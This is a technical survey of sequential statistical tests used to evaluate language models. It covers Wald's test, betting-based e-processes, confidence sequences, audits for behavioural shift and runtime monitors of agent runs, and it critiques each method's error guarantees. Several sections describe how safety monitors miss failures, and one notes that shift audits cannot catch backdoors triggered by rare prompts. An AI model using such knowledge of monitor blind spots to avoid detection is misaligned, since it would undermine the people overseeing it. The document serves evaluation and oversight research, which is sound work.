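The savings lack variation because every agent in the comparison passed every run, so the sum fell by the same amount each time and reached the boundary at the same point. With the stated error limits of 5% and 10%, a δ of 10 points and a θ of 99%, an unbroken series of passes ends the test at the 22nd run. The report presents the similar savings across models and scenarios as a sign that the method generalises, but any agent that never fails would give the same figure.

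The baseline of 100 runs also makes the saving look larger than it should. For a test against a fixed threshold with these settings, a sample of 34 runs is enough if two or more failures mean a fail verdict. Stopping at 22 runs instead of 34 saves about 35%.

No agent's pass rate dropped during these experiments, so they don't measure how often Wald's test would catch a drop. Bhardwaj reports a detection rate of zero for both the fixed and the sequential tests, and says that experiments with planted regressions are still in preparation. Bhardwaj's headline detection rate of 86% comes from a different test, which compares patterns in tool use, output length and other behaviour. Without planted changes, it is hard to know how many of those detections were false alarms.

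### Testing whether one answer dominates

ConSol, Lee and colleagues' method, decides when to stop sampling answers to a reasoning problem. The standard approach draws 40 or more answers and takes the most frequent one. ConSol stops once the most frequent answer, the leader, is far enough ahead of the runner-up. Each answer that matches one of these two counts as an observation, and the test ignores the rest. The two hypotheses are that the leader's true share of these observations is 50% and that it is 50.01%. α is meant to limit the chance of declaring a leader dominant when the two answers are equally likely, and β the chance of overlooking a dominant answer.

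Lee and colleagues set α at 5% but β at about 95%. They accept so many type II errors because an answer without a clear lead is often wrong anyway, and further sampling seems a poor use of money. In five combinations of model and benchmark, the method used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than drawing 40 answers. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points in four of them. In the fifth, it rose from 70% to 80%, or three more problems solved out of 30.

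Wald's test gives no useful guarantee with these settings. Because of overshoot, the firm limit on the first error is α/(1 − β) rather than α, and here that limit is 99.95%. In practice, the test stops when the leading answer is three votes ahead of the runner-up. It can never conclude that no answer dominates, because the leader would need fewer votes than the runner-up. If two answers are equally likely and no others occur, ConSol will almost always declare one of them dominant, after nine observations on average. In an example that Lee and colleagues give for a variant of the test, sampling stopped after 63 answers, with nine votes for the leader and six for the runner-up.

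The lead-of-three rule would make a very poor safety test, though it may still be a good way to save tokens. Suppose a model can either refuse or give a harmful reply, and it gives the harmful reply 10% of the time. Refusals will get three ahead first in 99.9% of evaluations. The evaluator would correctly conclude that refusals are more common, but would not learn whether a 10% failure rate is tolerable.

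Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, apply Wald's test to a similar problem. They group responses by final answer and weight each response by its rating from a reward model, a separate model that scores quality. The leader is the answer with the most weight. Each observation is whether the next response agrees with the leader. One hypothesis is that the leader's true share of responses is p0, which is below one half, and the other is that it is p1, which is above one half. They intend α to limit the chance of accepting a leader without a majority, and β to limit the chance of rejecting a leader with one.

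### Hypotheses chosen from the same data

Singh and Chowdhury say their sequential test performs well in practice but concede that it controls neither error rate. They give three reasons: the responses determine the two rates, the leader can change during sampling, and the method checks the sum after every response. The first two are problems, but the third is not, because Wald's boundaries already allow for a check after every observation.

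The method sets its rates after a few initial responses, for example four, which do not count as evidence. The lower rate p0 is one divided by the number of different answers so far, or just under one half if that is smaller. If the four responses give four different answers, p0 is 25%. A leading answer with a true share of 40% is not a majority, but it then lies in the indifference zone, where Wald's test does not limit the error rate. If the four responses had given only two different answers, p0 would have been just under 50%, and α would have limited the chance of wrongly declaring this answer the majority. Whether α covers a given answer therefore depends on how many different answers happen to appear in the first few responses.

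Restarts add to the problem. When the sum reaches the lower boundary, the method rejects the leading answer, resets the sum to zero and continues sampling. It also resets the sum, with new rates, whenever another answer takes the lead. An answer without a majority may therefore get several chances to be accepted. If each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once.

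ConSol avoids part of this by fixing its two rates beforehand, but it still picks the leader from the same answers it then uses as evidence. If the evaluator named one of two equally likely answers before sampling, a test with ConSol's boundaries would find that answer dominant 25% of the time. Because ConSol picks the leader afterwards, it finds the leader dominant close to 100% of the time.

To restore the error control, Singh and Chowdhury replace Wald's test with a separate e-process for each answer, a running measure of evidence that the answer's share exceeds one half. The threshold no longer depends on the responses, and a change in the leading answer does not matter because each answer has its own measure. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, this version was 8.2 points more accurate than picking the highest-rated response from a fixed number, with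 a 61.7% smaller budget. They point out that the method certifies only the model's usual answer, so it will quickly certify a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

A safety test is less exposed to this problem because the evaluator knows before sampling which label to count. The problem recurs if the evaluator uses early answers to choose what to test. Suppose the evaluator draws one answer to each of many prompts, picks a prompt whose answer was unsafe, and runs Wald's test on it with failure rates of 2% and 10%. If the test counts that first answer, a prompt with a true failure rate of 2% will get an unsafe verdict about 17% of the time. If the evaluator discards the first answer and draws new ones, the false alarm rate returns to 3.0%.

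The same precaution applies to the rates. The evaluator may use a pilot sample to check whether a proposed test is practical and adjust p0 and p1 accordingly, provided the pilot answers stay out of the test. The rates should still reflect what people are willing to tolerate. If the evaluator sets the acceptable rate to the one observed in the pilot, the test can only show whether the model behaves as it did before.

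### Scores instead of labels

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies Wald's test to numerical scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Several models debate a question in rounds, and after each round an LLM judge rates their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rating is one observation. The hypotheses are that the debate has not converged and that it has. The limit α applies to stopping a debate and declaring it converged when it has not, and β applies to giving up on a debate that has converged.

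When the judge gives scores instead of safe/unsafe labels, the evaluator has to specify the whole distribution of scores expected under each hypothesis, not just a failure rate. Morandi uses beta densities, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. In one example, the average score is 0.67 for converged debates and 0.37 for unconverged ones. A score of 0.85 then adds 4.71 to the sum, which is above the upper boundary of 2.94 for 5% errors, so the debate ends after one round.

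In simulations based on these densities, the test took 2.38 rounds on average, compared with five in a standard debate, and reached the right conclusion 98.3% of the time. This is weak evidence about real debates, because Morandi chose the densities so that the average number of rounds would match a planned figure, and drew the simulated scores from the same densities the test assumed.

In the simulations, error rates rose when rounds depended on each other, as they do when debaters read one another's arguments. The two error rates were 1.5% and 1.7% with no correlation between successive rounds, but 6.5% and 7.2% with a correlation of 0.6, which is above the 5% limit. Morandi expects correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 in real debates.

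Morandi then tried the method on real models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated, and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged. The hypotheses changed, so that one density now described debates that end in a wrong answer and the other described debates that end in a right one. Morandi estimated both densities from 40 questions per benchmark and tested the method on 200 others.

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Average model calls per question |
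|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one vote among three models | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K, five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K, debate with Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.06 |
| MMLU, one vote among three models | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU, five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU, debate with Wald's test | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the test ended nearly every debate after one round and saved almost three quarters of the calls. The drop in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. But a simple vote with no debate used even fewer calls and was no less accurate, so the test mostly saved calls on debates that were unnecessary.

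On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the judge's scores did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.95 for debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended in a right one. The sum barely moved, and 99.5% of debates reached the cap of eight rounds. Morandi argues that reaching no decision was correct because the scores were uninformative. That is fair, and the method also records capped debates separately from those where the test found evidence against convergence.

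The error guarantee depends on accurate densities, however. If Morandi had used the simulated MMLU densities on the real debates, a score of 0.95, the average for wrong answers, would have immediately ended the debate as converged. The GSM8K densities probably rest on very little evidence too, because the density for bad debates has to be estimated from wrong answers, and 40 questions at 99% accuracy yield fewer than one on average. An evaluator who replaced safe/unsafe labels with harm scores would have the same problem, because a model that rarely fails provides few examples of how the judge scores failures.

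### The nearest match to a safety verdict

None of these methods uses Wald's test to give a safe or unsafe verdict on repeated answers to a single prompt. AgentAssay has the most similar setup, because it repeats one scenario, labels each run and compares two rates that the evaluator can fix beforehand. To give such a verdict, it would need a judge that labels safety and a gate that accepts the sequential verdict as final instead of applying a fixed-sample test to the same runs. It would also need to be tested on agents whose failure rates are known and above zero, since the published experiments cannot show whether it catches failures.

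Bukkapatnam and Karuturi come closest in purpose to a safety verdict, because they ask whether something dangerous is rare enough to rule out. But they test how often a model can perform a task, and a model that can do something harmful may still refuse when a user asks. A safety verdict needs the same test applied to how often the model actually gives unsafe answers.

| Version | One observation | Hypotheses | Errors to limit | Main result | Does Wald's guarantee survive? |
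|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukkapatnam and Karuturi | Success or failure in one trial | Success rate at or above a threshold, or below it | Declaring a present capability absent, or an absent one present | Up to 40% fewer trials when the capability is absent | Yes, with independent trials and two rates fixed beforehand |
| Bhardwaj | Acceptable or unacceptable agent run | Pass rate at least θ, or at most θ − δ | Failing a good agent, or passing one that has got worse | 78% fewer runs, for agents that never failed | Yes for the sequential test alone, but not for the deployment gate |
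| Lee and colleagues | Answer that matches the leader or the runner-up | Leader's share is 50%, or 50.01% | Declaring a tie dominant, or missing a dominant answer | 64% to 89% fewer tokens, with similar accuracy | No, because β is about 95% and the data pick the leader |
| Singh and Chowdhury | Agreement of the next response with the leader | Leader's share is p0, below one half, or p1, above it | Accepting a leader without a majority, or rejecting one with a majority | Good performance in practice, by their account | No, because the rates depend on the responses and the test restarts |
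| Morandi | Judge's agreement score after one round | Debate has not converged, or has | Stopping too soon, or giving up on a converged debate | 73% fewer calls than a five-round debate on GSM8K, but over twice as many on MMLU | Only if the score densities are right and the rounds are independent |

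## What can be used when the failure rates cannot be fixed in advance?

Wald's test needs two failure rates, and an evaluator may have only one. A policy might require that a model answer a certain kind of request unsafely less than 2% of the time, without naming a higher rate that the test must detect. The evaluator may also want to change the prompts during the test, since people who look for failures write more prompts aimed at the weaknesses they find. The failure rate then varies from answer to answer, but Wald's two hypotheses each assume a single fixed rate p. Budgets can also grow or shrink unexpectedly partway through.

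Statisticians have built methods for these situations, called safe anytime-valid inference. The methods measure evidence against a hypothesis by how much money a gambler could have made by betting against it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the ideas to the 1930s and 1940s but dates most of the interest to after 2017.

### Betting on the labels

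Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model's failure rate exceeds 2%. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that p ≤ 0.02. Before each answer, the evaluator chooses a number λ between 0 and 50. The label then multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(x − 0.02),

where x is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. A larger λ wins more on an unsafe answer and loses more on a safe one. At λ = 50, a single safe answer takes everything.

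With λ = 0.08/0.0196, or about 4.08, an unsafe answer multiplies the wealth by 5 and a safe one by 0.918. These are the factors 0.10/0.02 and 0.90/0.98 from Wald's likelihood ratio for rates of 2% and 10%, so Wald's ratio is the wealth of a gambler who uses this λ for every bet. Other values of λ correspond to other unacceptable rates. For example, λ = 1.53 gives the ratio for 2% and 5%. According to Ramdas and colleagues, when the alternative is known exactly, the likelihood ratio is the bet against a hypothesis that makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest on average.

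When the wealth reaches 1/α times the original stake, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis and concludes that the failure rate is above 2%. For α = 5%, this threshold is 20 times the original stake.

### Why a false alarm is unlikely

If the failure rate p is at most 2%, the next factor averages 1 + λ(p − 0.02), which is at most 1, so the expected wealth never exceeds the original stake of 1. Stopping does not change this, because it is equivalent to betting nothing from then on. The wealth is therefore an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true.

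Now let the evaluator stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or at answer n if it has not got there by then. Let R be the probability that it got there. Because the wealth is never negative, its expected value at the stop is at least R × 1/α. That expected value is also at most 1, so

R × 1/α ≤ 1, and therefore R ≤ α.

Since n has no upper limit, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, named after Jean Ville, whose 1939 thesis connected probability with betting. It makes the test anytime-valid, meaning the evaluator can check the wealth after every answer and stop for any reason without raising the false alarm rate above α.

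Wald's upper boundary in the running example was 19 instead of 20. It can be slightly lower because his test also stops at a lower boundary, and a run that stops there can't go on to cross the upper one.

The proof allows the failure rate to vary between answers, as long as each answer's rate is at most 2% given the earlier answers. The evaluator can therefore change the prompt after every answer, based on all the earlier ones. A rejection then means that at least one prompt had a failure rate above 2%, but it does not show that the average rate was above 2%. The bound can still fail if the system returns stored copies of an earlier answer, because after one unsafe answer the next is almost certain to be unsafe too.

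The evaluator can also base λ on earlier answers, because they determine only the bet on the next answer, which the evaluator has not yet seen. This avoids the mistake in ConSol, which picks the leading answer and then counts the same answers as evidence for it.

The test can also resume after the budget runs out. If the wealth was 8 when testing stopped and someone later pays for more answers, the evaluator can continue from 8. A developer who dislikes the result may not start again from 1 and report only the second test.

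### How large should the bet be?

A bet that suits one failure rate can do badly at another. The table gives the average number of answers before the wealth reaches 20, ignoring overshoot, for bets aimed at failure rates of 5% and 10%. In the last column, the evaluator splits the stake equally between the two bets.

| True failure rate | Bet aimed at 5% | Bet aimed at 10% | Stake split between them |
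|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 184 | No finite average | At most 227 |
| 7% | 85 | 90 | At most 105 |
| 10% | 47 | 36 | At most 44 |

A gambler who bets for a 10% failure rate bets too much if the model's rate is 5%. The gains from unsafe answers roughly cancel the losses from safe ones, so the wealth fluctuates without growing. Splitting the stake equally between two bets limits the harm from choosing the wrong rate. The combined wealth is always at least half of what the better bet would have produced with the whole stake, so it reaches 20 no later than the better bet alone would reach 40. At a failure rate of 10%, splitting takes about eight more answers than betting for the right rate from the start.

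The evaluator can spread the stake over many possible failure rates, which statisticians call the method of mixtures, or adjust the bet size λ as failures come in. Both methods remove the need to choose the alternative failure rate p1 in advance, but they don't restore Wald's limit on missed failures. If a test has not rejected after 200 answers, the model may be safe, or it may be unsafe and the bets poorly chosen.

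Some evaluators only need an alarm. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, studied a set of machines that each return a safe or unsafe result when operated. They track Wald's ratio for each machine and discard the machine if the ratio reaches 1/α, but never declare a machine safe. They prove that this rule discards every machine at or above the unacceptable failure rate, after a finite number of trials on average, and keeps a machine at or below the acceptable rate indefinitely with probability at least 1 − α. The same rule would suit a team that keeps grading a deployed model's answers, if it accepts that the false alarm limit applies to the whole life of the test rather than to each month.

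### The opposite bet

Failing to reject p ≤ 0.02 does not show that a model is safe. To show that, the evaluator has to bet against the hypothesis that the model is unsafe. For the hypothesis p ≥ 0.10, the label multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(0.10 − x),

with λ between 0 and 1.11. Safe answers now win money and unsafe ones lose it. If this wealth reaches 20, the evaluator concludes that the failure rate is below 10%, and the chance of a missed failure is at most 5%.

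With λ = 0.889, a safe answer multiplies the wealth by 1.089 and an unsafe one multiplies it by 0.2. These are the reciprocals of Wald's factors. An evaluator who makes this bet alongside the earlier one with λ = 4.08, and stops when either wealth reaches 20, is running the conservative version of Wald's test. In the earlier example, where only the 12th and 30th answers were unsafe, the wealth from the bet on an unsafe model has fallen to 0.05 by the 75th answer, and the wealth from the opposite bet has just passed 20.

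Betting all the wealth on each answer, with λ = 1.11, is faster if the model gives no unsafe answers. The wealth reaches 20 after 29 safe answers in a row, but one unsafe answer reduces it to zero permanently. This is equivalent to the fixed plan of 29 trials without a failure. With smaller bets, the wealth takes longer to reach 20 but can recover after a failure.

The test needs many more answers when there is only one threshold. If the policy limit is 2% and the evaluator wants evidence that the model is below it, even the all-in bet needs 149 safe answers in a row. A model with a true rate of 0.5% takes about 366 answers on average, and one with a true rate of 1% takes about 960. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the evaluator aimed at exactly the right rate. A model at 2% will usually get no verdict. Wald's test avoids this problem through its indifference zone, which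 an evaluator with a single limit does not have.

An evaluator can recover some of the lost power when the sampling budget runs out. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) proves that the false alarm rate stays within α if, when sampling stops, the evaluator draws a number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and rejects if the wealth is at least U/α. With a final wealth of 8 and α at 5%, the evaluator has a 40% chance of rejecting when the ordinary rule would not. But two evaluators with identical answers could then announce different verdicts, which makes the rule a poor fit for a safety decision that other people have to trust.

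### Confidence sequences

The evaluator can bet against every possible failure rate at once. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, run a separate game for each candidate rate m between 0 and 1 and drop m once the wealth in its game reaches 1/α. The remaining rates form an interval that changes with each answer. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in the true rate's game has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α, so the chance of ever dropping the true rate is at most α. Statisticians call this series of intervals a confidence sequence. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of covering the true rate at all sample sizes simultaneously, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at one sample size fixed beforehand.

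One version is simple enough to work out by hand. If the evaluator spreads the stake evenly over all possible failure rates, the wealth against m after k unsafe answers out of n is

1 / ((n + 1) × P(k; n, m)),

where P(k; n, m) is the binomial probability of exactly k unsafe answers out of n at rate m. The interval then consists of every m for which P(k; n, m) is greater than α/(n + 1).

| Unsafe answers out of 100 | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
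|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 7.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0.7% to 16.0% |

The intervals are wider because they allow testing to stop at any time. Spreading the bet evenly over all failure rates is wasteful for a model that seldom fails, since half the stake goes on rates above 50%. Better bets give narrower intervals. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt the bet in each game to the data so far and report much narrower intervals than standard methods give. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that some of those standard methods, the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals, are special cases of betting.

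The same betting games work when the judge gives each answer a harm score x between 0 and 1. The factor 1 + λ(x − m) still averages 1 when the mean score is m, whatever the distribution of scores. Unlike Morandi's debate test, a bet on the mean needs no probability density for the scores. It does need the mean score to stay constant given the earlier answers, so an evaluator who changes the prompts can test whether every prompt is below a limit but can't put a confidence sequence around a single failure rate. The bets use only the judge's scores, so correcting for its mistakes also requires some human labels.

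### Auditing a model for a change in behaviour

Developers keep fine-tuning models after a safety evaluation, and a regulator with access only through an interface can't see what has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to detect such changes. They send each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring function rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The hypothesis is that the two score distributions differ by at most a tolerance ε. It doesn't involve a failure rate, and nobody has to predict how the behaviour might change.

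A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, places the bets. If the original model's answer scores b and the current model's answer scores b′, the wealth changes by a factor of

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The distance between the models is the largest average gap in φ that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bet does not increase the wealth on average. The network's outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth cannot go negative.

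Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and saved ten corrupted versions of each. With ε = 0, α = 5% and up to 2,000 prompts per test, the audit detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect versions that differed more from the original. When they compared each original model with itself under different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

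A tolerance of zero is usually too strict, because even a harmless change in sampling settings shifts the scores. Richter and colleagues therefore set the tolerance, ε, to 0.0038, the distance that such a change produced in Llama 3. They tested five versions they had fine-tuned on tasks with no apparent connection to toxicity, and at low tolerances the audit flagged all five every time. One of these five had the highest average toxicity of all the versions tested, higher than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less.

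When Richter and colleagues raised the tolerance to around the true distance for one of the versions, 3 of 24 tests gave a false alarm at two settings, or 12.5% against a limit of 5%. They give 8.6% as the maximum chance of this result, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms. The chance of three or more is 11.6%, so the excess is even more plausibly due to chance. The true distance was also only an estimate.

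A detected shift may be an improvement. In another experiment, the audit compared translations by Llama 3 with those by Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better, and detected a difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts. An auditor would still have to check the scores to see which way they had moved. The audit also measures change from the original model, so it will not flag a model that was unsafe at the start and has not changed. Richter and colleagues add that such a test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare prompt activates.

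### When the auditor chooses the next question

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses evaluators who change course during a test. Practitioners often examine only 10 to 50 cases and pick each one after seeing the previous results. Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least 5% of inputs and on which the system's accuracy falls below a threshold. The hypothesis they call the model's null is that no such group exists. At each step, the auditor picks a group on which the system looks weak, draws a case from it and bets that the answer will be wrong. Because the bound allows the prompts to vary, the auditor may choose the group by any method, including intuition.

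The paper compares several ways of betting. The simplest is Wald's likelihood ratio with a fixed lower accuracy. Another re-estimates the accuracy from earlier cases before each bet. A third spreads the stake over possible starting points, so that the auditor does not lose all of it while still searching. Combining the second and third methods detected the most failure modes in the main simulations, which used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers and a threshold of 85%. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases.

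Another audit tested a real system that extracts social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold at 83%, the same combination again detected the weakness most often. The auditor was not given the categories, but it came to concentrate on those with low accuracy.

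To decide whether a system passes, the auditor tests the null hypothesis that, from some point within a budget of m cases, every group the auditor picks will be a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before case m, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find a failure mode within the budget. After case m, the auditor bets on correct answers rather than incorrect ones, and the system passes if the auditor's wealth reaches 1/α.

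A pass, which rejects the auditor's null, establishes only that at least one group the auditor picked after case m was not a failure mode. Both nulls are false when a failure mode exists but the auditor misses it or moves on, and a pass then does not count as an error. In the simulations, auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems with a planted weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading such a pass as proof of robustness. They show that a pass comes to mean that no failure mode exists only as m grows without limit, and only if the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually if one exists.

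The small sample sizes also depend on the 85% threshold. Even with the boldest bet, a system needs 19 correct answers in a row after the search to pass at that level. If 98% of answers had to be safe, it would need 149, in addition to the m cases used for the search.

### Watching a single run

The methods so far treat each answer or pair of answers as one observation. *E-valuator*, by Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), applies an e-process to the steps within one agent run. After each step, another model, called a verifier, scores the work done up to that point, and the monitor uses these scores to test the hypothesis that the final output will be correct. A false alarm therefore means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

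The evidence is again a likelihood ratio, the probability of this sequence of scores among failed runs divided by its probability among successful ones. Successive scores depend on one another, which is not a problem if the ratio is calculated to account for that dependence. But nobody knows the two distributions, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio at each step from past runs with known outcomes. An estimated ratio need not average 1 under the hypothesis that the run is successful, and Ville's threshold of 1/α then loses its guarantee. They therefore record the estimated ratio's highest value in each run of a separate set of successful runs, and use these values to choose a threshold that, with high confidence, at most a share α of successful runs would exceed. With their settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs, and with fewer the monitor never raises an alarm.

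They tested the method on six datasets of mathematics and question answering, with three agents. On HotpotQA, a question-answering set, with false alarms limited to 40%, the results were:

| Monitor | Failed runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Estimated ratio with a randomised Ville threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Raw verifier score, no calibration | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

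On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens when runs predicted to fail were stopped early. A 40% limit on false alarms is very loose, though it may be tolerable when a false alarm only means running the agent again.

### Does a simple threshold do as well?

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, question whether a monitor of this kind needs a sequential test. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed level. They choose the level from labelled past outputs so that false alarms stay within a limit, either on average over possible calibration sets or with high confidence for the particular set used. They compared both versions with E-valuator and its variant that keeps Ville's threshold, using the same scores and calibration data for all four monitors.

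On MATH, with solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, the high-confidence threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator. The Ville variant caught the most at strict limits on the false alarm rate, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded the limits of 5% and 10%. E-valuator caught the most on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, while the simple thresholds caught the most on FineHarm, a set of single harmful exchanges. The thresholds also raised alarms earlier on all the datasets.

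These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sadhuka and colleagues. Their calibrated threshold on the verifier's score is almost the same rule, yet on HotpotQA it caught fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator. The verifiers may explain the difference. For HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues used Claude Haiku 3.5, a general model that output a probability as text, whereas Schirmer and colleagues mostly used classifiers trained to score mathematical steps or harmful content. If a single score is nearly decisive, accumulating evidence adds little. Schirmer and colleagues found that the choice of signal matters a great deal. With false alarms limited to 30%, monitors that used a trained verifier caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, and those that used the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

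The speed advantage is also less clear than it looks, because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases, but late, will therefore appear slower than one that misses them.

One argument for using thresholds instead of E-valuator is that the evaluator can choose a threshold that limits missed detections rather than false alarms, while E-valuator offers no limit on missed detections. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses would provide that limit. The monitor would then clear runs instead of flagging them, and any run not cleared by the end would be treated as suspect.

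The comparison covers monitors that watch one output unfold, with labelled outputs of the same kind available for calibration. Both E-valuator and the simple thresholds lose their guarantees if the outputs in use differ from those in the calibration set. The comparison does not cover repeated answers to a prompt, where the observations are fresh labels and the question is how often the model fails. In that setting, the hypothesis p ≤ 0.02 fixes the odds of every bet, so the evaluator has no ratio to estimate and needs no calibration data, and Ville's threshold holds exactly. The estimation errors that hurt the Ville variant on Mistral would not arise. Schirmer and colleagues did not test the simple alternatives for this setting, which are a fixed sample or Wald's test with two chosen rates.

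## When is it better to stop at a precise estimate than at a verdict?

Wald's test and the betting tests stop when the evidence supports a verdict on whether the failure rate is above or below a threshold, but the rate itself may still be very uncertain. To estimate it more precisely, an evaluator can instead stop when the interval around the estimate is narrower than a width chosen beforehand, such as a few percentage points. The evaluator may then still not know which side of the threshold the rate is on, because the interval can include the threshold.

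Suppose a developer will release a model only if it answers a certain kind of request unsafely less than 5% of the time. The evaluator checks the results after every 100 answers and stops when a 97% interval for the failure rate is under 5 points wide. After 400 answers, 20 are unsafe. If the evaluator began by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the interval runs from 3.1% to 7.9%. That is narrow enough to stop, but almost useless for the release decision, because the interval includes 5% and the probability that the model exceeds that limit is about 55%. Even if the true rate is 4.5%, the evaluator would need about 8,000 answers to have an even chance of getting an interval wholly below 5%.

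Wald's test at rates of 2% and 10% can reach a verdict while the estimate of the failure rate is still imprecise. If the second and fourth answers are unsafe, the summed log-likelihood ratio reaches 3.05 and the test returns an unsafe verdict after four answers. The 97% interval at that point runs from 12% to 88%, so the evaluator knows that the model probably fails too often but not how often. If the true rate were 50%, narrowing the interval to a width of 5 points would take about 1,900 answers and would almost certainly not change the decision.

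A decision rule is the right choice for testing a model against a release threshold or comparing two models. In a comparison, the evaluator can stop once the difference is clearly above or below zero, or clearly too small to matter. A precision rule is the right choice for a published score, because readers will compare the score with limits that the evaluator doesn't know.

A decision rule can also badly distort a published score. Wald's test stops at the second failure if it comes within the first five answers, which happens in 8% of runs for a model that fails 10% of the time. The observed failure rate is then at least 40%. Precision rules have a milder bias in the other direction. With the same 97% interval, now checked after every answer, testing stops after 68 answers if all of them are safe, but takes about 370 if 5% are unsafe. A model that fails 3% of the time starts with 68 safe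 answers in 13% of runs, and its observed failure rate is then zero.

### How optstop decides to stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an open-source package from AISI that applies a precision rule to evaluations of language models. AISI's *Optimal stopping* motivates this by noting that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that a fixed plan keeps using tokens on questions that are already settled. The evaluator sorts the prompts into groups, usually one for each combination of model and task, and the package can stop sampling a single prompt or a whole group.

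For pass/fail scores, each prompt i in a group has its own success rate θᵢ, which depends on two numbers that all the prompts share:

θᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ + σzᵢ)), where zᵢ follows a standard normal distribution.

The number μ sets the typical success rate, and σ sets how much prompts differ. With μ = −3 and σ = 1, a typical prompt has a success rate of 4.7%, and prompts one standard deviation to either side have rates of 1.8% and 11.9%. The model is hierarchical, so the estimate for a prompt with few answers also uses the other prompts' answers, through μ and σ. This matters because testing stops earlier on some prompts than on others.

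The Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of μ and σ is before any data, and updates it with the scores. By default, the prior for μ is centred on a 50% success rate and puts about 95% of its weight between 5% and 95%. The package then simulates many sets of per-prompt success rates that fit both the prior and the scores, and averages each set. The narrowest range that holds 97% of these averages is the credible interval. Sampling of the group stops when this interval is narrower than a threshold δ, set to 5 percentage points in the main experiments.

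A second rule stops the group once the interval is barely shrinking. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so it shrinks more slowly as a run goes on, but four times as many answers would still halve it. AISI therefore overstates the case when it describes this as the point where "the data has nothing more to tell us". In a test with loosened settings, the rule saved 75% to 81% of trials whether the target width was 5 points or half a point. An evaluator who needs a particular width should check which rule ended the run.

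### The safeguard near zero

Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, because a single success may be what a test of dangerous capabilities is meant to detect. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ, so the actual width must fall below 1 point instead of 5. In the simpler calculation with a single failure rate, this would raise the number of identical answers needed from 68 to 348.

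The safeguard works only at the low end of the scale. Pilditch reasons that rare failures matter less once a model can clearly do a task, but in a safety evaluation they matter most. If an evaluator scores a refusal as 1 and an unsafe answer as 0, the safeguard adds no caution for a model that refuses 99.5% of the time. Scoring the unsafe answer as 1 activates the safeguard. Even then, the package keeps every prompt's rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, so an evaluator could never use it to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%.

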